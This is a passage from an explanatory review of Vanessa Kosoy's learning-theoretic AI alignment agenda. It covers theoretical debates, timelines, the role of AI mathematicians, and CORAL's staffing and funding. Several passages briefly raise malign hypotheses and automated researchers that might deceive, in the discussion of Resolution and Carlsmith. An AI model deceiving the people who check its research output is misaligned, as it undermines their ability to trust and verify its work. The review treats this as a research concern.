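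Kosoy replied that a security proof in cryptography covers every possible attack without listing any of them. She agreed that an AI must learn which thoughts are productive, and said she was trying to formalise this with "Turing RL", the early name for metacognitive agents. She also said her framework does have room for an AI with harmful goals inside it, since such an AI can appear as a malign hypothesis in the prior.

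These replies show that the framework can describe the danger, but not that anyone can prove a bound for an AI that searches for hypotheses the way Byrnes describes. The main guarantees for metacognitive agents are still missing, so his prediction about what the proofs will look like remains untested.

### Is deep learning already an example?

Byrnes also suspected that Kosoy was thinking only of algorithms that resemble Bayesian updating, and pointed out that many successful learners don't look Bayesian. Kosoy answered that her assumptions concern what an algorithm achieves, not how it works inside. In a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, she claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the long run for some natural prior. She thinks this includes deep reinforcement learning, although nobody yet knows the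 right prior or how fast the regret shrinks.

The claim depends heavily on what "natural" means, because one can defend many bad algorithms by choosing a prior to suit them. In the box with two buttons, for example, the policy "always press left" has no regret under a prior that assigns probability 1 to Box L. The claim is therefore informative only when somebody describes the prior.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy finds it plausible that transformers, the type of network behind language models, already learn with something like the frugal universal prior she is looking for. If so, a theory of that prior would also be a theory of existing AI. She doesn't give this research priority, partly because academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough might help people build more powerful AI.

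In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained that theorems show no efficient algorithm can learn from arbitrary data, even when some neural network would fit the data perfectly. Yet networks learn from text, sound and images, so the real world must have some general property that makes it learnable. Kosoy guesses that the world is made of parts, and that processes at different scales are largely separate. In her funding appeal for CORAL, she writes that a theory of such structure may explain why deep learning generalises, or may lead to rival algorithms with strong guarantees.

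She described three ways in which the theory could affect real systems:

- Researchers develop a theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, and combine this with the theory of agents.
- The theory leads to new algorithms that replace deep learning.
- Engineers build systems that nobody can prove anything about, but model them on simpler algorithms that have proofs.

The third path needs the least theory but gives the least assurance. It fits her view that good concepts can improve a design even if nobody calculates anything with them.

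Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, defended infra-Bayesianism to a colleague who did not expect formal learning theory to be relevant. The colleague objected that existing theories don't explain why neural networks generalise. The same network can learn to read handwritten digits from correctly labelled images, or memorise random labels and fail on new images. Generalisation can't be explained by the network alone, so a theory has to assume something about the world.

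Demski replied that infra-Bayesianism does make such an assumption, namely that partial descriptions of the world can be true and useful. We could have lived in a universe where predicting anything required a model of every particle. If an infra-Bayesian agent has a true partial model that would let it earn a certain amount of reward, it will eventually earn at least that much. The colleague found the assumption reasonable and agreed that the theory might help one day, but saw little progress towards that so far. Demski granted that a theory could explain the success of neural networks without producing anything able to compete with them.

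### Competing with language models

In 2025, Demski suggested developing safer AI technology that the leading companies could switch to. One commenter expected that any version of infra-Bayesianism able to compete with language models would be a small change to how companies already train them. It might adjust the training objective so that the model behaves more cautiously in unfamiliar situations. Few of the theorems would still apply, and engineers would mainly be borrowing the idea of being pessimistic under uncertainty. The commenter didn't expect explicitly Bayesian methods, whose reasoning people can inspect, to match huge neural networks at language soon.

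Demski thought this showed a lack of imagination. He suggested neural designs, close to current ones, that would learn a model of the world and plan with it, instead of having whole chains of reasoning trained on a reward signal. He expected these designs to be more transparent, but called the idea very speculative. The commenter agreed it was possible in principle but thought it would be very hard to catch up with language models quickly.

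Kosoy rejected the premise. She didn't usually regard a safer language-model agent as a viable route to aligned AI, and her best guess for one was still Physicalist Superimitation. She also thought researchers need a theory of agents before they can be confident about which approach is promising. When the commenter doubted that anyone could complete such a theory, she compared it to complexity theory, which is useful and rigorous even though its central conjectures remain unproved.

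She declined to discuss rough practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought spreading the information might be dangerous. This caution makes sense if theoretical advances can make AI more powerful. But it leaves outsiders little to judge by, since the only infra-Bayesian agent anyone has described publicly is a toy program that chooses between two options.

### How much time is there?

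In 2023, Kosoy thought that progress had been pretty good for the hours invested and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole project. She ended *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* by saying she would see her readers in 2028, and added "I hope" in a footnote. That December she told Petillo that AI capable of threatening humanity was probably still decades away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had funded her work, had by then turned to influencing policy because it believed there was too little time to develop a theory.

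By 2025 her estimate was somewhat more cautious: she thought it more likely than not that more than 15 years remained, and that no method was likely to reduce the risk noticeably within two years. When she invited applications for a fellowship in the summer of 2026, she called the agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical problem. She wrote that even successful governance would only buy time, and that the agenda was the way to use that time.

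If Kosoy's 2025 estimate is right, the agenda probably has until at least 2040. Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, thinks superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. After what AI achieved in mathematics in 2026, an expected wait of "multiple decades" is hard to defend, though nobody can rule out a wait that long.

A slow theoretical programme would benefit more than most from a pause in AI capabilities work. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (Kosoy, 2023) describes a "conservative metastrategy" that begins by stopping as much of that work as possible. This would give theorists more time, but they can't bring it about themselves. Without a pause, the theory would have to advance much faster than it has so far.

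### What can AI mathematicians do for the agenda?

AI itself might speed up the work. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* lists delegating alignment research to AI as a separate strategy from value learning, which includes Kosoy's protocol, but the two could be combined by having AI work on her open problems. A reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* complained that people talk about armies of automated researchers without thinking about what those researchers should do, and suggested that solving Kosoy's problems could be one of their main jobs. Another reviewer thought the agenda overrated compared with approaches that rely on automated research from the start.

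AI is already changing research in the theory of machine learning, the field the agenda belongs to. Kearns and Roth (2026), who work in that field, report in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* that AI tools can write rigorous proofs from a high-level sketch. For one paper, they already knew the outline of the proofs, and AI filled in the details. In more recent papers, they say, AI contributed ideas that were crucial to the final results.

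AI has also begun to settle well-known open problems. Resolution points to AI's refutation of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) notes that language models have solved other long-open problems for a few thousand dollars of computing. If an AI writes its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, people can trust the result without reading the proof. This is very useful for a programme that aims to prove things about AI.

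AI can also overturn assumptions that people rely on. Kosoy would accept a well-supported conjecture where a full proof of alignment is out of reach. But the unit distance conjecture stood for decades and turned out to be false, so an AI whose safety depended on an unproved conjecture now looks riskier than it did in 2023.

Faster mathematics also doesn't guarantee that alignment research will be finished in time, because companies can use the same AI mathematicians to develop better learning algorithms. Byrnes noted that Kosoy considers research on regret bounds as relevant to making AI more capable as to aligning it.

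### Proofs are easier to check than definitions

The agenda's open problems differ in how much an automated mathematician could do with them:

| Task | Example | What can check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prove or refute a precise conjecture | A short program that uses coin flips rarely generates a policy with a high agency score | A proof checker |
| Extend a theorem | Predicting the regular part of a sequence when that part involves chance | A proof checker |
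| Find a fast algorithm with a stated guarantee | Learning robust Markov decision processes | A proof checker |
| Turn an informal idea into a conjecture | The AI and its user end up with similar beliefs | Human judgement |
| Choose a definition | Which agent counts as the user | Human judgement and facts from other sciences |

AI could probably make rapid progress on the first three tasks. The last two are more central to the alignment problem, and the agenda's history shows why a proof checker isn't enough for them.

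Kosoy's conjecture about when two goals lead to the same behaviour was false as stated. An AI could have found the counterexample. But one possible repair, comparing the goals only on histories the agent can reach, might be too weak for her protocol, and someone who just wanted a true theorem could have adopted it.

The monotonicity principle is an even clearer case. It followed from the definitions of infra-Bayesian physicalism, so a proof checker would have accepted it. But it left an AI with no reason to prevent suffering, and people had to notice that this was unacceptable.

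Mathematicians had agreed for decades on the statement of the unit distance conjecture. No agreed statement exists for "this AI does what its user values". If an AI produced both the definition and a correct proof, people would still have to decide whether the definition meant what they wanted.

Resolution is the largest planned attempt to automate theoretical alignment research. It hopes to raise $100–150 million at first, and its founders come from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that applies theory to neural networks. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and they think theory makes automation safer because attempted proofs can catch false progress that experiments miss.

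But the founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI doesn't yet have the research judgement of the best humans. They aren't confident that automation will work in time, even if the AIs aren't trying to deceive anyone, because some mistakes in work that depends on judgement are very hard to catch. They are interested in agent foundations, the field that includes Kosoy's agenda, among other areas. They expect to apply some of its ideas to existing language models, a more modest use than Kosoy has in mind.

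Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, distinguishes two ways to decide whether to trust research: evaluating the output and evaluating the process that produced it. A proof checker evaluates the output, so the AI that wrote the proof doesn't have to be reliable or even honest. No such check exists for a proposed definition of "the user". People would have to understand the definition themselves or trust the AI that suggested it, and trusting the AI would mean assuming much of what the theory is supposed to establish.

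Understanding mathematics takes time. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu describes how the mathematician Terence Tao divides mathematical work into generating proofs, verifying them and digesting them. AI has sped up the first two, but Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced". Collas goes further and argues that human understanding was always the real product of mathematics, and that theorems and proofs are by-products.

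A company that only wants a faster algorithm can use one that works even if nobody understands it, but Kosoy's plan requires people to check whether the assumptions behind an alignment proof hold for a real machine and a real user. Even if automated mathematicians finished many of the proofs in weeks, researchers might still have years of work deciding what to prove.

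## How many people work on the agenda?

Two people, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, work on the learning-theoretic agenda as their long-term research. Including the time others put in, the total is about three full-time researchers. Roughly a dozen people have contributed public work since the start of 2023, though some have moved on.

The last figure depends on who is counted. One reasonable method is to count everyone with public research, a research project or a detailed explanation of the theory from that period, and to list each person once, in the group with the closest tie to Kosoy. This leaves out people who wrote about infra-Bayesianism earlier, such as adamShimi, and people who have only commented on drafts.

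| Group | People | Number | Latest known work on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term researchers | Vanessa Kosoy, Alex Appel | 2 | Papers in 2025; Kosoy was still recruiting in 2026 |
| Past or part-time collaborators | Gergely Szűcs, Marcus Ogren, Brittany Gelb | 3 | Szűcs 2024, Ogren and Gelb 2025 |
| Fellows and scholars whom Kosoy mentored | David Matolcsi, Hanna Gabor, Ali Cataltepe | At least 3 | Matolcsi 2023, Gabor and Cataltepe 2024 |
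| People who use the ideas without such a tie | Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues; one independent researcher seeking a better measure of simplicity | At least 4 | Aryal and colleagues 2026 |

Gelb is the hardest to classify. Appel and Kosoy recommend that newcomers read her introduction, but she isn't on CORAL's team. Someone who counted only formal collaborators might move her to the last group.

The count of mentored researchers is probably too low. In February 2025, Kosoy gave five completed projects by former scholars as examples of a typical student project. A few months earlier, she had mentioned students with an unpublished draft. Some of these scholars and students may never have published under their own names.

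Kosoy could also easily be counted more than once, because she has three positions. She leads research at CORAL, directs AI research at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), and is a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion in Israel. She says her doctoral research is the same as her research for the other two organisations.

### What the yearly surveys estimate

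As a rough check, a yearly survey of technical AI safety research estimates the agenda's staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time count as one. The estimate was two in 2023, three in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and still three in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

The 2024 edition estimated three FTEs but named only Kosoy and Appel, so the third FTE was either someone else or several people's part-time work. The 2025 edition added Szűcs, but it lists no work of his from that year, and CORAL's description of its team includes only Kosoy and Appel. Szűcs may have been working on something unpublished, or the surveyors may have carried his name over from the paper on quantum mechanics.

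It's hard to read much into a change from two to three, because the surveyors spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, and Arb Research says its members aren't specialists in most of what they cover. But their estimate fits the count by name, with two people working steadily and a handful of others together adding perhaps one more person's time.

This isn't unusually small for theoretical alignment research. In the same survey, Arb Research estimated one to ten full-time equivalents for the Alignment Research Center's work on explaining neural networks mathematically, and one to five for Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AI. By contrast, it estimated that more than 500 people work on adjusting models by training on their outputs, a method that AI companies use on their own models.

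### CORAL's money

Kosoy and Appel have tried to add a third researcher to CORAL. Kosoy asked for the money on Manifund, a website where people propose projects for others to fund, but raised nothing. The money would have covered about a year of salary, employment costs, administration and travel to conferences. The new researcher would have needed training first, and would then have worked with Kosoy and Appel on papers.

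CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. That is $200,000 for each member of the team, although the figure may include money for students or other costs. The funds came from five places:

- the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body
- a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who gets to direct it
- the Long-Term Future Fund
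- the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)
- the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund and MIRI funded Kosoy personally rather than CORAL. The funding sources are varied, but at least one of them, a lottery, is hard to rely on from year to year.

The appeal is undated but probably from 2025 or later, since it lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the past year's funding sources. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes neither CORAL nor ALTER, but its 2025 list includes both. The appeal could be earlier if the fund had supported Kosoy's work through another organisation. There is no public sign that CORAL has hired anyone since the appeal.

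The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) recommends $140,000 for CORAL's general support. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the charity Ashgro. Several panels of evaluators, called tracks, each decide how to divide part of the round's funding. The Freedom Track recommended $71,000 for CORAL, the Main Track $47,000, and the Fairness Track nothing. The other $22,000 was based on a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's judgements. CORAL received $50,000 of the $140,000 before the round ended.

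At the rate CORAL had been spending, $140,000 would last about four months. It was 0.4% of the roughly $34 million recommended in the round. The fund recommended more for other small groups doing mathematical work on alignment: $593,000 for Sam Eisenstat's research programme, $276,000 for Timaeus and $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth. These amounts don't measure quality, because applicants ask for different sums and have different costs.

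ALTER, a different organisation with its own budget, received a separate recommendation of $82,000, including $22,000 that the fund would pay only if other donors also gave money. The fund doesn't specify how much of this, if any, was for Kosoy's research.

It's hard to tell whether the agenda's funding is growing. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* found $123,000 in publicly announced grants for 2023 and 2024, far less than CORAL later spent in one year. Either funding rose or the announcements missed a lot of it. The sources also differ on who funds the agenda. Arb Research lists the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as funders in 2025. CORAL's appeal mentions neither, perhaps because it covers a different period.

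### Four years of recruiting

The Manifund appeal was one of several attempts to find people. Kosoy advertised two jobs in the spring of 2022, and has since relied more on prizes and mentoring:

| Date | Opportunity | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | A job helping to explain infra-Bayesianism | Closed |
| April 2022 | A job for a mathematician working on the agenda | Closed |
| September 2022 | A prize and a "fast track" into alignment research at ALTER | Closed |
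| October 2023 | A track in MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors | Closed; at least five projects by Kosoy's MATS scholars by early 2025 |
| February 2025 | Kosoy's own mentorship programme, with two to four places | Cancelled for lack of funding |
| 2026 | A place with Kosoy in the PIBBSS summer fellowship | Applications closed; no results public yet |

The count of MATS projects may include some from before the 2023 track, since Matolcsi published his review of infra-Bayesianism in February of that year.

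MATS's *Agent Foundations* describes a track with demanding entry requirements and Kosoy as its only mentor. Ideal candidates would already have proved difficult original theorems and turned a vague idea into a rigorous one. They would also know probability theory, the theory of computation, topology and functional analysis, and knowledge of seven other fields was a bonus. All applicants had to solve a set of mathematical problems. Those who got in had an hour-long group call with Kosoy each week, detailed comments on their drafts and a reply to most messages within a day or two.

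Applicants didn't get a one-sided picture. The same description directed them to Matolcsi's mostly critical review, alongside Kosoy's own statement of the agenda.

The 2025 programme would have been more ambitious. Kosoy planned to pay two to four people from the end of May to the end of August. They would work mostly online, with weekly video calls and a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. The typical applicant would be a doctoral student or postdoc in mathematics or computer science, although Kosoy didn't require formal credentials. Each applicant would take a mathematical test in April. The best participants would become leading candidates for further grants or jobs, which Kosoy hoped to create.

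She reported that interest was "modest" and asked people who had decided against applying to tell her why. Later she announced that the programme wouldn't happen that year for lack of money, and pointed people to the PIBBSS fellowship instead. She didn't publish the number of applications. She had at most four places, so modest interest might have been enough to fill them.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a summer fellowship with many mentors. Kosoy joined it in 2026, which spared her from organising and funding a programme alone. She offered the same kind of projects as in 2025, and wrote that exceptional fellows might get a paid research fellowship at CORAL afterwards, depending on funding. It isn't publicly known whether anyone has received one.

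Mentoring has produced several useful pieces of work, including Gabor's on haggling and Cataltepe's on string machines, but it hasn't given CORAL a third permanent member. Matolcsi is the clearest case of someone who learned the theory and then left. By 2024 he was on the Alignment Research Center's theory team, and in 2025 he published an essay on the obstacles in that group's agenda as well.

### Why are there so few?

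Kosoy attributed the programme's cancellation to a lack of money, and the unsuccessful Manifund appeal suggests that the problem was real. But she doesn't treat money as the only obstacle. In the appeal, she lists three likely ways for the project to fail: CORAL doesn't find a suitable researcher, it hires someone who turns out not to be skilled enough, or the chosen research direction doesn't work out.

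Suitable people are bound to be rare. They must be able to prove new theorems, know or quickly learn several areas of mathematics, and want a career in AI alignment. Someone with those skills can presumably find a more secure job at a university or a much better-paid one at an AI company. Within alignment, other theoretical groups compete for the same people.

Would-be applicants gave more practical reasons. Vinayak Pathak said applying took a fair amount of time and asked to see the list of projects first. Kosoy then added nine examples. A commenter called Gurkenglas had postponed the decision until after a course on learning theory, whose timing made it seem connected with the programme, though it wasn't. Both problems are easy to fix, but two replies are very little evidence, and people who found the agenda unconvincing or had never heard of it were less likely to answer.

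The difficulty of the material has probably kept some people away. In 2021 there was little to read except long technical posts. Kosoy has since published a reading list, in November 2023, and video lectures, in October 2024. Both were available when she announced the 2025 programme, but interest was still modest, which suggests that better teaching material alone doesn't solve the problem. Gelb's later introduction might help more because it explains why someone worried about AI should care about the theory.

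### Would more researchers help?

Kosoy wrote in 2025 that the agenda had many "shovel-ready" research directions that people could pursue in parallel, and that it needed more researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI is less hopeful about alignment research in general. He has argued that much of it is serial, meaning that each step depends on insights from the one before. Adding people to serial work doesn't speed it up much.

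The disagreement matters a lot for a group as small as CORAL. Suppose the whole agenda would take one researcher 110 years. (The number is invented.) If S of those years are serial and P can be divided among n people, the time needed is

S + P/n

The table compares a case where most of the work can be divided with one where most of it can't:

| Researchers | Years needed if S = 10 and P = 100 | Years needed if S = 90 and P = 20 |
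|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 60 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 92 |
| 50 | 12 | about 90 |

In the first case, going from two researchers to ten saves 40 years, and hiring is one of the best things anyone could do for the agenda. In the second, it saves eight years, and the agenda is too slow however many people join. The same calculation applies to automated mathematicians, which would increase n without shortening S.

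The agenda's recent history partly supports Kosoy. In 2024, Kosoy published work on bandits, Cataltepe on string machines, Gabor on haggling and Szűcs on quantum mechanics, and none of them had to wait for the others. The nine sample projects from 2025 are similarly varied, and include metacognitive agents, string machines, a version of the bridge transform for infinite sets, and theorems about why selection produces agents. A newcomer could start on any of these after learning the basics.

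But starting separate projects is easier than combining them into a theory, and adding researchers before the definitions are settled can create extra work. For example, Ogren has revised the definitions behind Szűcs's results, so someone has to recheck those results. If ten people had built on the old definitions, there would be ten sets of results to recheck.

Some of the most important steps also come in a fixed order, first the efficient prior, then the measure of agency, then the protocol. People can work on a crude version of a later step before the earlier one is finished, as Kosoy did when she defined agency without limits on computing time. That saves some time, but they may have to redo much of the work.

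Kosoy's own time is a more immediate limit. She proposed most of the ideas that newcomers work on, guided much of their research and mentored them almost alone. In 2025 she planned to take at most four people and do most of the mentoring herself, perhaps with some help from others. If she took four fellows every year and one in four stayed, CORAL would gain one researcher a year. It could grow faster once the people she had trained were able to supervise others, but those who leave after finishing a project don't add to the number of supervisors.

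Kosoy's claim is convincing for the next few researchers. There are more well-defined problems than people to work on them, so a third or fourth member of CORAL would probably have enough to do. There is no evidence yet that the agenda could make good use of 50 researchers. Soares's argument is strongest for the steps that require a new definition, because two capable people have sometimes worked on one for several years and ended up replacing the definition they started with.

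Soares was also one of six evaluators on the Main Track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. That track contributed $47,000 to the amount recommended for CORAL, but the fund publishes only the total for each track, so his opinion of the agenda can't be inferred from it. In any case, someone could believe that research is mostly serial and still want to pay the people doing it.

### What follows from a small team

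The number of researchers matters for judging the agenda's pace, but not for judging whether its theorems are true, such as the regret bounds that Appel and Kosoy proved in 2025. Survey estimates for 2023, 2024 and 2025 add up to about eight researcher-years of work. Kosoy's thesis, the extension of the decision-estimation coefficient, the work on haggling and the repair to physicalism all date from those three years, which is a respectable output for that amount of work.

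It also means that many problems are still open partly because hardly anyone has tried them. The agreement conjecture, on which PSI's protection against malign hypotheses depends, has had far less attention than a famous conjecture that has gone unproved for decades, so the lack of a proof is only weak evidence that it's hard. It might be quite easy, or false for some simple reason that a new reader would notice within a week.

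The recruiting difficulties are also weak evidence about whether the theory is right. If well-paid jobs had been available, the failure to attract more mathematicians after four years of invitations would be a stronger reason to doubt that the theory is as important as Kosoy believes. But Kosoy had to cancel a programme of at most four people, and it's unclear how many mathematicians seriously considered the agenda and rejected it.

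The team's small size is more worrying when it comes to finding mistakes. Seven people, including Byrnes, Abram Demski, Daniel Filan and John Wentworth, reviewed a draft of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, and Kosoy credits the reviewers with finding errors, so there are capable readers outside CORAL. But reading a draft takes much less effort than working through the mathematics. The 2024 and 2025 surveys list only one critique of the agenda, the same one in both years, written in 2023 by Matolcsi, who had learned the theory from Kosoy. Examining a definition such as "the user" in similar depth would require comparable preparation, which few people have had.

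The agenda also depends heavily on Kosoy. Appel is the only other long-term researcher, and the published plans for the alignment protocol are Kosoy's. If she stopped working, anyone continuing those plans would have to work from essays, forum comments and recorded lectures.
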